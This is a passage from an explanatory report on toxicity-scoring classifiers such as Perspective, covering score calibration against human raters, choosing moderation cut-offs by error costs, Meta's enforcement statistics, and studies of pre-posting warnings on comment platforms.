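Vidgen and colleagues avoided these assumptions by measuring the relationship between scores and human judgments directly. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British general election. They then sampled 1,000 of these tweets, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective scores. They would have learned little about high scores from a purely random sample, which would have consisted mostly of low-scoring tweets.

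Five annotators labelled every tweet without seeing its score. All had at least six weeks' experience labelling hateful content and received two more weeks of training. They still disagreed widely. One marked only 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic, and another marked 103. The team took the majority vote on each tweet and fitted a smooth curve that gives the probability that a tweet with a given score is judged toxic.

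A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 20 percent, far below the 84 percent that Jigsaw's interpretation of the score implies for a panel of five. The curves for the individual annotators also lay well below Perspective's scores.

Perspective nevertheless ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899, but its scores were poor estimates of probability. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, which is 0 for perfect predictions. They fitted the curve on 80 percent of the tweets and tested it on the rest, where it reduced the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.06. Answering 0.5 for every tweet would also get 0.25. The even sampling makes the raw scores look worse than they would on ordinary traffic, where most tweets score low and are harmless, but the improvement is still large.

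Prevalence alone does not explain the results well. If 10 percent of tweets are toxic, the correction turns a score of 0.7 into a probability of about 20 percent. But the rate in the full collection was probably lower, because no annotator marked much more than 10 percent as toxic even in this sample, which had a far larger share of high-scoring tweets. If the real rate was 3 percent, the correction would give about 7 percent at a score of 0.7, much less than the annotators found.

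The definition of toxicity may also have affected the results. The annotators used Jigsaw's public definition, which is narrower than the instructions Jigsaw gave its own raters, so those raters would probably have marked more of the tweets as toxic. The annotators were all university-educated Europeans aged 18 to 30, and other readers might have judged the tweets differently.

Adding up raw scores can badly inflate an estimate of how much abuse someone receives. If 50 tweets each have a calibrated probability of 0.2, about 10 of them should be toxic. If the same tweets each had a raw score of 0.7, adding those scores would give 35. Vidgen and colleagues recommend labelling an evenly spread sample and fitting a new curve for each new collection. Their confidence intervals narrowed more slowly as the number of labels approached 1,000, so a site would not need an enormous sample.

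### Ratings from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) made a similar comparison with a much larger and more varied group of raters. The researchers recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". A comment counted as toxic if the middle rating was at least "moderately toxic".

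The study reported how often Perspective agreed with the raters in each band of scores, and the share of toxic comments can be calculated from those rates. The last column of the table shows what the prevalence correction would predict for the middle of each band if 5 percent of comments were toxic. The table leaves out three bands, including 0.7 to 0.8, where the share can't be calculated because the study's cut-off of 0.75 falls inside the band.

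| Perspective score | Toxic according to raters | Predicted at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7% | 2% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 19% | 6% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 24% | 9% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 37% | 23% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 51% | 50% |

Raters considered only about half of the comments in the top band toxic (a caption in the paper gives 45 percent). The correction fits that band well but predicts too little toxicity in all the others. Assuming a higher prevalence would fit the middle bands better but predict too much toxicity at the top. No single prevalence fits the whole table, so the correction is at best a rough guide for these sites.

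The raters' shares also depend on the study's design. They would have been higher if "slightly toxic" had counted as toxic. The sampling avoided most of the worst comments, on which raters would have agreed, and this may have lowered the figure for the top band.

Gehman and colleagues found closer agreement in a small check. Three of them agreed with Perspective's verdicts, using a cut-off of 0.5, on 88 percent of 100 web documents and 80 percent of 100 texts written by the language model GPT-2. But most web text is harmless, and a classifier can agree with people about harmless text without being reliable at 0.9. In the larger study, agreement was 98 percent in the lowest score band.

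Jigsaw's "8 out of 10 people" also doesn't specify which people. In the larger study, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.84 times as high for participants for whom religion was very important as for those for whom it was not important, with other traits held equal. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants. If half of the raters for whom religion was not important called a comment toxic, about 65 percent of otherwise similar, very religious raters would too, so one score cannot give the right share for both groups.

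### Probability and severity

Even a perfectly calibrated score would not measure how bad a comment is. Almost everyone agrees that "You are an idiot" is rude, so it should score high, although it does little harm. A veiled threat such as "I know which school your children go to" could frighten the person who receives it, but many readers would find nothing wrong with it out of context, so it can score lower than the insult.

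*Moderate text*, Google Cloud's guide to a separate moderation service, warns that a higher score does not necessarily mean more severe content. "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second describes worse violence. Vidgen and colleagues similarly warn that a comment with twice the Perspective score is not necessarily twice as likely to be abusive or twice as abusive.

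In the study of Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, the correlation between Perspective's scores and people's five-point ratings was only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though all five raters rated it not at all toxic. The researchers also examined 100 comments that Perspective had rated much less toxic than people did, and about 9 percent were threats of violence or rape.

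Some newer services score severity separately. AWS's *Score definitions* describes a score in Amazon Bedrock that rates how strongly a text matches a category such as hate or violence, rather than how sure the model is. Perspective's nearest equivalent, SEVERE_TOXICITY, is still the probability that raters would put a comment in the "very toxic" category. Moderators who review comments in order of their TOXICITY score may therefore read many crude insults before they reach a threat.

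## Choosing one cut-off: wrongly flagged against missed comments

A site that acts on one score with one cut-off can reduce the number of comments it wrongly flags only by missing more abusive ones, and vice versa. The best balance depends on how common abuse is on the site, what happens to a flagged comment and how much harm each kind of error does.

### A day with a million comments

Suppose a large site receives 1,000,000 comments in a day, of which 2 percent, or 20,000, are abusive. At a low cut-off, its classifier flags 80 percent of the abusive comments and 5 percent of the others. At a high cut-off, it flags 50 percent of the abusive comments and 0.5 percent of the others.

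| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments flagged | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Abusive comments missed | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 49,000 | 4,900 |
| All flagged comments | 65,000 | 14,900 |
| Precision | 25% | 67% |

At the low cut-off, three in four flagged comments are harmless, because the site has 49 acceptable comments for every abusive one.

The high cut-off flags 44,100 fewer acceptable comments than the low one but misses 6,000 more abusive ones, or about one extra miss for every seven wrong flags avoided. That may be worthwhile if the site deletes everything it flags. If moderators read each flagged comment first, a wrong flag only delays the comment and takes a little of their time, which makes the low cut-off more attractive.

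The low cut-off also requires more staff. In 2017 each moderator at The New York Times handled roughly 860 comments a day. At that pace, the site would need about 76 moderators for the low cut-off and 17 for the high one.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to choosing a cut-off. It is 94.7 percent at the low cut-off and 98.5 percent at the high one. A site that flagged nothing would stop no abuse, yet it would be correct on about 98 percent of comments, a higher share than at the low cut-off.

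Precision also changes with prevalence, even if the classifier and the cut-off stay the same. On a site where 10 percent of comments are abusive, the same recall and false positive rates would give a precision of 64 percent at the low cut-off and 92 percent at the high one. At 0.2 percent prevalence, precision would be 3 and 17 percent. A cut-off that works well on a hostile forum can therefore produce mostly wrong flags on a friendly one.

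### The cost rule

If a site can decide how bad one error is compared with the other, it can calculate its cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is abusive, *C*_FP the harm of flagging an acceptable comment and *C*_FN the harm of missing an abusive one, with correct decisions counted as zero harm.

1. If the site flags the comment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP.
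2. If the site lets the comment through, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *C*_FN.
3. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP < *p* × *C*_FN.
4. Solving for *p* gives the rule: flag the comment when *p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

The site only has to decide how bad a wrong flag is relative to a miss. If the two errors are equally bad, it should flag comments that are more likely than not to be abusive. If a wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If a miss is four times as bad, the cut-off is 0.2.

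The same reasoning applies to the two cut-offs in the example. The lower cut-off produces 44,100 more wrong flags and 6,000 fewer misses, so it is better only if a miss is more than 7.35 times as bad as a wrong flag.

The rule only works with probabilities calibrated to the site's own comments. If Perspective's scores are calibrated on a half-toxic dataset, the site has to reverse the prevalence correction to find the matching score. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4. At 2 percent prevalence, acceptable comments outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1, so the odds on the balanced scale are 4 × 49 = 196. The matching score is 196 / 197, or about 0.995.

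| How bad a wrong flag is compared with a miss | Cut-off as a probability | Balanced score at 10% prevalence | Balanced score at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as bad | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| A quarter as bad | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| A tenth as bad | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The cut-offs are close together near the top of the scale. At 2 percent prevalence, a site that considers wrong flags four times as bad as misses should use 0.995, and one that considers them equally bad should use 0.98. These differ by only 0.015, so a small error in the scores could cancel the difference. A curve fitted to the site's own labelled comments, as Vidgen and colleagues recommend, would be a safer basis for the choice.

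The rule also treats every miss as equally bad, although missing a death threat is much worse than missing a crude insult. It adds together harms to different people, since a wrong flag mostly harms the comment's author and a miss mostly harms the target of the abuse, while the site decides how to weigh one against the other. A low average harm can also hide that some groups of authors are wrongly flagged more often than others.

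### Cut-offs that Jigsaw and its users chose

In its documentation, Jigsaw advised social scientists who study harassment to experiment with cut-offs of 0.7 or 0.9, "similar to typical moderation use cases". For sites with human moderators, it said the choice might depend on how many comments they could review. A site with few moderators might hold comments that score 0.9 or more and publish the rest. A team large enough to read every comment might spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model was least certain. ModsysML, a content moderation tool, copied this advice into its own guide.

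Jigsaw recommended a higher cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95 for engineers who filter toxic text out of training data, because low cut-offs "increase the potential for bias". Losing one harmless document out of millions does little damage, which on its own would favour a lower cut-off. But a filter that keeps making the same mistake can remove much of the harmless text about a particular group, which matters more than losing any single document.

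In December 2021 Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most users, including The New York Times, set their cut-offs between 0.7 and 0.9. The article explained these as 70 to 90 percent confidence, with 0.5 as a coin flip. At best, this interpretation holds only for a site where half the comments are toxic.

The comment system Coral used a default cut-off of 0.8, which dates from 2017. According to The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a commenter whose comment scored above the cut-off could revise it, and if the new version still scored too high, Coral hid it until a moderator decided. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, the feature's technical guide, instead says Coral will reject such a comment. The difference matters for the choice of cut-off because wrongly rejecting a comment harms the commenter more than wrongly delaying it.

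The cost rule also works in reverse, to infer a site's priorities from its cut-off. At 2 percent prevalence and on a balanced scale, a site that flags comments scoring 0.8 or higher acts as if a miss were about 12 times as bad as a wrong flag. The ratio is 21 for a cut-off of 0.7, about 5 for 0.9 and under 3 for 0.95.

Those ratios may be reasonable for a site that only asks commenters to reconsider or sends comments to a moderator. They are harder to defend for a site that deletes comments automatically, since few editors would delete a dozen acceptable comments to stop one rude one.

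These ratios assume a balanced scale, and direct measurements can contradict that assumption. In the large study of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, raters judged 37 percent of the comments with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 to be toxic. At that rate, a site that sets its cut-off in this band is treating a missed toxic comment as 1.7 times as bad as a wrong flag. Sites that share the default of 0.8 may therefore be making quite different trade-offs without knowing it.

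*How to select thresholds*, a guide from Unitary, another moderation company, recommends that each customer label a random sample of its own content and test every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For customers who are unsure what to optimise, it suggests the cut-off with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example of a million comments, that is the high cut-off, with an F1 of 0.57 against 0.38 for the low one. But F1 doesn't reflect how bad the site considers each error. A site that considers a miss ten times as bad as a wrong flag should prefer the low cut-off.

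Unitary also publishes default cut-offs, which it chose using its own datasets, for customers who have no labelled data. These are 0.9 for toxic text and insults and 0.6 for obscene text. Unitary warns that its scores are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.5 might mean 20 percent confidence for one category and 70 percent for another.

### A representative day on Twitter

The example of a million comments uses an assumed prevalence and assumed error rates. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured how well detectors work on real traffic. They started with nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and left out retweets. They then drew random samples of 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and from each of four countries where most tweets are in English, 240,000 in total.

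Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the team used the majority label. Tweets counted as hateful if they attacked people for a characteristic such as religion, gender or political allegiance, and other insults counted as offensive. Hate speech by this definition is narrower than toxicity, so the team tested Perspective's IDENTITY_ATTACK score instead of TOXICITY.

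On average, 0.7 percent of tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India. Offensive tweets were much more common, outnumbering hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

The team measured performance by average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. As a site lowers its cut-off, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, so it is not the precision a site would get at its own cut-off. A detector that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision close to the prevalence, here about 0.7 percent.

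Across the models, average precision was 9.4 percent on these tweets, compared with 40 percent on the datasets researchers normally use and 87.2 percent on HateCheck, a set of test sentences. The table shows the results for Perspective's IDENTITY_ATTACK.

| Language | Average precision on research datasets | Average precision on a day of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40% | 38% |
| Spanish | 51% | 34% |
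| German | 54% | 19% |
| Portuguese | 31% | 15% |
| Indonesian | 66% | 11% |
| Arabic | 19% | 10% |
| English | 59% | 10% |
| Turkish (not supported) | 31% | 7% |

The two columns differ partly because hate speech datasets usually contain a much higher proportion of hate than ordinary traffic does. On a dataset that was half abusive, the low cut-off in the example would have a precision of 94 percent instead of 25 percent.

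The detectors also gave high scores to offensive tweets without a hateful target, which made up almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Political hate was common on Twitter but rare in most research datasets. Some of Perspective's low figures may also reflect a difference in definitions, because Jigsaw did not design IDENTITY_ATTACK specifically for attacks on political groups, which made up two-thirds of the hateful tweets in German.

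The full curves show that no single cut-off gave even the best detector more than 50 percent precision and more than 50 percent recall in any of the twelve samples. The high cut-off in the example, with 67 percent precision and 50 percent recall, is therefore more optimistic than any result Tonneau and colleagues found for hate speech. The estimates for individual samples are rough because each contained only 31 to 430 hateful tweets, but the result was the same in all twelve.

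### How much people would have to read

Tonneau and colleagues concluded that detectors made too many errors to remove tweets on their own, and calculated how much human review would be necessary. To find more than 80 percent of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10 percent of everything posted. In English that would mean 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take about 6,000 people working at The New York Times's pace. About 0.4 percent of English tweets were hateful, so if moderators found 80 percent of them this way, only about 3 in every 100 tweets they read would be hateful. If they read only the highest-scoring 1 percent, they would find between 20 and 40 percent of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

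Two years later, some of the same researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). They labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day, this time following Twitter's own rules, which did not protect political groups. The average prevalence of hate speech across the eight languages was only 0.29 percent. Again, no cut-off gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, found most of the hate only by flagging many harmless tweets. The team gave it instructions but no training on labelled examples, so a tuned or newer model might do better.

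Perspective's IDENTITY_ATTACK score still ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2 percent of scores. Only 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful, so a moderator who read that top slice would find about one hateful tweet in every 22. That precision is far too low for automatic deletion, but much better than reading tweets at random, which would turn up one hateful tweet in every 345.

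The team then simulated a system in which moderators read the tweets that seemed both most hateful and most popular. Three moderators checked each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour. With the staff numbers Twitter reported in 2023, they would have prevented about a quarter of people's engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80 percent of that engagement in English would have cost $66 million a year, or about 1.3 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

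These results are more favourable than those in *HateDay* partly because the goal is different. A few popular tweets account for much of the engagement, so moderators can prevent a lot of it without finding most hateful tweets. The results also look better because the simulation uses reactions during a tweet's first ten minutes to decide which tweets to review, then measures success by the share of those same reactions that moderation would have prevented. A real moderator who waited for that information could only prevent later reactions, so the result depends on how well early popularity predicts them.

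The team also checked how many of the tweets Twitter had removed. After five months, only 20.4 percent of the hateful ones were gone, and users had deleted some of those themselves. Whatever rules and cut-offs Twitter used, it missed about four in five hateful tweets, so it erred mostly by letting abuse through.

### Meta's decision to require more confidence

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its balance between the two errors in January 2025. It uses its own classifiers and moderates pictures and videos as well as text, but it faced the same choice as a site that uses a toxicity score. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, which implies a precision of 80 to 90 percent.

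Meta made several changes at once, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It raised the cut-offs of its automated systems and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. It switched off systems that made too many mistakes and gave other systems more information. For less serious violations, it relied more on users' reports and less on its own searches.

Meta said that by the end of March it had cut mistakes in the United States by half. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent on a weekly basis. But as Social Media Today pointed out, the number of mistakes can fall simply because a company removes less. If a platform makes 1,000 removals with a precision of 85 percent, 150 of them are mistakes. If it makes only 500 with the same precision, 75 are mistakes, although each removal is as likely to be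 wrong as before.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) included the company's first global precision figures, which were above 90 percent for Facebook and above 87 percent for Instagram. It also reported that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content produced. Both statements describe the same mistakes, but precision is measured against the content removed and the second figure against all content. With hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, 0.1 percent would be hundreds of millions of mistakes.

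By mid-2026, average precision was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The estimate for December 2024 was 80 to 90 percent, so precision may have improved by more than ten percentage points or hardly at all. The earlier estimate also left out large-scale spam attacks, and Meta has not published an earlier figure calculated the same way as the later ones.

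Precision does not measure how much abuse a platform misses. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company calculates it by relabelling a sample of the content it has acted on, so an abusive post that Meta left up can never enter the sample. A platform that removed only the most blatant threats could report almost perfect precision while leaving up nearly all other abuse.

For the other side of the trade-off, Meta publishes "prevalence", the share of views that go to violating content, which differs from the share of comments that are abusive. Reuters' *Facebook gives estimate of bullying harassment on its platforms for first time* (2021) reported that people saw bullying or harassment in 14 to 15 of every 10,000 views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2021. The figure was 6 to 7 by the end of 2024 and rose to 7 to 8 in the first quarter after the change. Meta blamed the rise on a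 spike in sharing in March.

Meta acknowledged that its effort to make fewer mistakes had let more violent and graphic content through. This is the clearest sign of a downside, although the category has little to do with abusive comments. The table gives the share of views on Facebook and Meta's explanation for each change.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
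| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher (no figure in the summary) | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes in how reviewers labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

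The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the figures cannot show how much of the rise came from higher cut-offs, because Meta changed its detection systems and its measurement method during the same period. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would also start using AI tools to measure prevalence, which makes comparisons with earlier years even harder.

Meta's January announcement also lifted restrictions on what people could post about immigration and gender, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Once the rules allow a remark, it no longer counts towards prevalence, however many people see it. Prevalence could therefore stay stable even if posts that the old rules would have banned increased.

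Counting views also gives little weight to abuse aimed at one person. A threatening comment that only its target reads adds one view to the total, while a crude video may add millions. If higher cut-offs let through thousands more of these threatening comments, Meta's prevalence figure would barely change.

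## Using scores before a comment is published

Sites respond in different ways when a comment's score reaches the cut-off. ThemeHouse's *Google Perspective Integration Options*, the manual for a forum add-on, lists the main choices in one menu: notify the user, send the post to the moderation queue or block it. The forum's administrator sets the cut-off and picks the attributes, and the add-on acts if the score for any one attribute reaches the cut-off.

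A site whose moderators used to read every comment can also use low scores to publish comments immediately, as Rieder and Skop mention. Since most comments score low, this affects far more of them than warnings or rejections do.

### One comment in Coral and in Discourse

On sites that use Coral, the default cut-off is 0.8. If a reader writes a comment that scores 0.86, Coral warns that it may break the guidelines and lets the reader edit it or submit it unchanged. Coral then checks the score again. If the edited comment scores 0.6, it appears under the article. If it scores 0.82, Coral withholds it and sends it to the Reported queue, where a moderator sees the score and decides whether to publish it.

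Readers get only one chance to rethink each comment. Coral's 2017 announcement of the feature, *toxic avenging*, explains that this makes the system harder to game. With unlimited attempts, a reader could keep adjusting an insult until the score fell far enough. In the announcement's example, someone puts full stops inside a swear word after the warning, and Coral still sends the comment to a moderator.

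By default, Coral waits 300 milliseconds for a score from Perspective and skips the toxicity check if the score takes longer, according to Coral's list of settings. That limit is tight because the model Jigsaw introduced in 2021 typically took about 200 milliseconds. When Perspective is slow, an abusive comment can therefore appear without a warning or a review, unless something else catches it, such as the site's list of banned words. Holding every comment until its score arrived would prevent this but delay many harmless comments.

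If a site publishes comments when a score is late and handles error messages the same way, it will keep publishing comments without a toxicity check after Perspective closes, unless someone replaces the service.

The Discourse plugin checks a post twice, before and after the author submits it. If the draft scores above the first cut-off (Discourse suggests 0.85), the plugin asks the author whether they are sure they want to post it. After submission, the plugin flags the post for moderators if it scores above a second cut-off of about 0.9. A post that scores 0.87 therefore triggers a warning but no flag.

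A user's report in *Perspective Plugin* shows that the second check runs as a background job, so a slow response doesn't delay the post but can leave abuse visible for longer. The same user found that the plugin stopped working when they restricted their access key to one website, because Google then returned an empty response.

### What a wrong flag costs

Discourse gives "I f*****g love you man" as an example of a harmless post that its standard settings would flag. On a Discourse forum, the author has to confirm the post, and a moderator later dismisses the flag. On a Coral site, an author who doesn't edit the comment has to wait for a moderator to review it. A forum that blocks such posts would not publish it at all.

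In the earlier example of a site with a million comments a day, the low cut-off flags 49,000 acceptable comments. The site would lose all of them if it rejected every flagged comment, but if it only warned people before they posted, it would lose just the comments they then decided not to post. In an experiment on Twitter, people cancelled 9 percent of the replies that triggered a warning. At that rate, the site would lose about 4,400 acceptable comments, nearly as many as the 4,900 it would lose by rejecting comments at the high cut-off.

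The comparison is rough because nearly all of the Twitter warnings were about offensive replies. People warned about an inoffensive comment might be more willing to post it anyway, or they might be more annoyed and leave. Either way, a site can't assume that warnings do no harm.

Holding a comment does more harm the longer the wait. A ten-minute delay matters little, but a comment that a moderator approves the next day may appear after everyone else has left the discussion.

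### What people did after a warning

Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw was encouraged by results from the computer game League of Legends, where 92 percent of players changed their behaviour after automated warnings about sexist or abusive remarks. The results in comment sections were more modest.

OpenWeb began an experiment with Jigsaw in May 2020 on sites including AOL, Newsweek and Sky Sports. It covered about 50,000 users and 400,000 comments, and compared a test group that saw warnings with a control group that did not. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* reports that 34 percent of warned users edited their comment and 36 percent posted it unchanged. 12 percent left, and 18 percent tried to post the comment again, for example as a reply to another comment.

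Among the users who edited, 54 percent produced a comment that OpenWeb considered permissible. Jigsaw wrote in *Helping Authors Understand Toxicity, One Comment at a Time* that these comments met community standards and were published. But Simon's figure also includes comments that OpenWeb sent to a moderator instead of rejecting automatically, and moderators may have rejected some of those. So at most about 18 percent of warned users edited their comment and had it published, half the roughly 35 percent whom Jigsaw credited with improving their behaviour.

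The difference between the test and control groups was smaller. OpenWeb approved 2 to 4 percent more of the test group's comments. Simon gives no margin of error and does not explain how OpenWeb assigned users to the groups. OpenWeb was also promoting the feature to publishers.

OpenWeb later extended the warnings to 41 publishers. Lang's *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* reports on 1.9 million comments that triggered a warning in January 2021. The share of users who edited their comments hardly changed, but the share who left rose from 12 to 21 percent. Lang attributes the increase to trolls, spammers and people having a bad day. Those who left could also include people who had written something acceptable and could not see what was wrong with it.

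Coral ran a similar test on two websites owned by the newspaper company McClatchy. After a warning, 36 percent of commenters edited their comments on one site and 40 percent did on the other. Jigsaw mentioned only the 40 percent when it announced its traffic figures in 2021.

The strongest evidence comes from Twitter. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week randomised experiment in early 2021 with 219,052 users who had tried to send an offensive reply in English. Up to twice a day, half of them saw a message that let them edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. The other half saw no message.

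| Test | Edited | Posted unchanged | Gave up | Tried to repost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWeb, 2020 | 34% | 36% | 12% | 18% |
| OpenWeb, January 2021 | 33% | 30% | 21% | 16% |
| McClatchy, six weeks | 36% | About 40% | About 20% | – |
| McClatchy, 12 weeks | 40% | About 40% | About 20% | – |
| Twitter, 2021 | 22% | 69% | 9% | – |

The Twitter row counts replies, while the other rows count people. People on Twitter ignored warnings far more often, perhaps because their reply would be posted even if they ignored the warning. On OpenWeb and Coral, a commenter who did so risked having the comment rejected or delayed.

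Users who saw the warnings sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies during the experiment, 6.4 percent fewer than the control group's average of 6.20. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the warnings did not noticeably discourage people from taking part.

Twitter used its own classifier instead of Perspective and set a strict cut-off. Before the experiment, five annotators reviewed each of 1,929 replies that would have triggered a warning, and most of the five judged the reply toxic in 95 percent of cases. At the low cut-off in the example of a million comments, only 25 percent of warnings would be justified. People who see mostly mistaken warnings might soon stop reading them, so a site with a less precise classifier might not get the same result.

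The largest improvement Jigsaw reported was at the Southeast Missourian, a small newspaper, where the share of comments "very likely" to be toxic fell by 96 percent. But the paper introduced the warnings while redesigning its comment system in 2018, and there was no control group. The redesign could have changed who commented and how often.

### Did authors become civil or only reword?

Editing a comment does not necessarily make it more civil. OpenWeb examined hundreds of edited comments, and Jigsaw reported that 44.7 percent of the people who edited had removed or replaced offensive words and 7.6 percent had rewritten the whole comment. Nearly half did something else, such as putting spaces between the letters of an insult, complaining about the warning, or changing a part of the comment that had not caused the problem.

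The successful categories included comments that improved only slightly. In Simon's example of replacing an offensive element, the commenter changed "crap" to "stuff" and cut a closing remark about Democrats, but left the rest as it was. In an example of a complete rewrite, the commenter replaced a string of insults with a statement that the target was going to hell.

Katsaros and colleagues compared the original and edited versions of 100 replies. They judged 37 less offensive, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. Combined with the other figures, this gives a rough account of what happened to every 100 replies that triggered a warning:

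- People sent 69 unchanged and cancelled 9.
- They made about 8 less offensive.
- They edited about 13 without making them less offensive. In 4 of these they only disguised a swear word, and in 5 they made no real change.
- They made fewer than 1 more offensive.

The warning therefore improved or prevented about one reply in six, which is a real change but far smaller than you would expect from the share of people who edited their replies.

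Disguised swear words could also have inflated the measured fall in offensive replies. Katsaros and colleagues counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the warnings, so a reply with asterisks in it might have scored below the cut-off and counted as an improvement. Users in the test group triggered just under two warnings each, which works out at about 0.08 disguised replies per person. The total fall was 0.40 replies per person, so disguises added after a warning could explain only about a fifth of it. People who learned to disguise words before any warning appeared would increase that share.

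There were also signs of a lasting effect. In the test group, 4.3 percent fewer people wrote a second offensive reply than in the control group, and 12.9 percent fewer wrote a fifth. The offensive share of other people's answers also fell, from 3.1 to 2.9 percent. But people cancelled 11 percent of replies at their first warning and a smaller share at each later one.

Clearer explanations might help people who edit the wrong words. *RECAST* (2021) presents an interactive tool for exploring how a toxicity model works, and most participants in its evaluation said it helped them understand the model. The same knowledge would also help someone trying to evade the filter.

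Recent experiments have mostly used other approaches. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) found that encouraging curiosity on an independent social media platform led people to ask more questions and write less toxic comments, without reducing engagement. Such a prompt needs no toxicity score, so it doesn't single out harmless comments. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4.1 flags comments that do not show intellectual humility. The researchers keep the intended and posted versions of every comment, so they can check directly whether people change their tone or only their wording.

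More intensive help does not necessarily work better. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk to an AI chatbot. In this experiment with 893 people, toxic behaviour over the following month did not differ significantly from that of a control group.

*Queueing for Civility* (2025) proposes delaying potentially toxic comments so that commenters can cool down, and 83 percent of the people surveyed thought a delay would curb impulsive comments. Their expectations are weak evidence of how people would behave under a delay. Designers might already have learned from the League of Legends figure to be wary of any early success.

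### Comments near Facebook's cut-offs

Unlike a deletion, a warning lets the commenter decide whether to post. Simply comparing people whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else wouldn't show whether deletion changes what people write next, because people who write threats probably differ from other users in many ways and would behave differently even if Facebook did nothing.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compared Facebook comments that scored just above and just below a cut-off. It covered 412 million comments by adult users in the United States from June to August 2022. The scores came from Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement, which had two cut-offs. If a comment scored above the lower one, Facebook hid it from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it scored above the higher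 one, Facebook deleted it immediately and warned the author.

Suppose the cut-off for deletion is 0.90. A comment that scores 0.901 is probably no worse than one that scores 0.899, and the two commenters should be similar too, but Facebook is much more likely to delete the first comment. If commenters' later behaviour changes abruptly at 0.90, the deletion is the likely cause, because nothing else about the comments should change abruptly there. This method is called regression discontinuity.

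In practice, the cut-off did not settle every case. Facebook could delete a comment below it after a user reported it, and another system could spare a comment above it. The team therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the probability of deletion:

effect of deletion = (later violations just above − later violations just below) / (probability of deletion just above − probability of deletion just below)

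For example, suppose the probability of deletion rises from 10 to 60 percent at the cut-off, and the average number of later violations falls from 0.25 to 0.20. That drop of 0.05 is an average over all authors, but crossing the cut-off changed whether Facebook deleted the comment for only half of them. Dividing 0.05 by 0.5 gives the effect, which is 0.1 fewer later violations for each author whose comment Facebook deleted because it crossed the cut-off.

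The method assumes that commenters could not deliberately keep their scores just below the cut-off, which is plausible because Facebook did not show them the scores. Too few comments score exactly at the cut-off, so the team used those within 0.05 of it and gave more weight to the closest.

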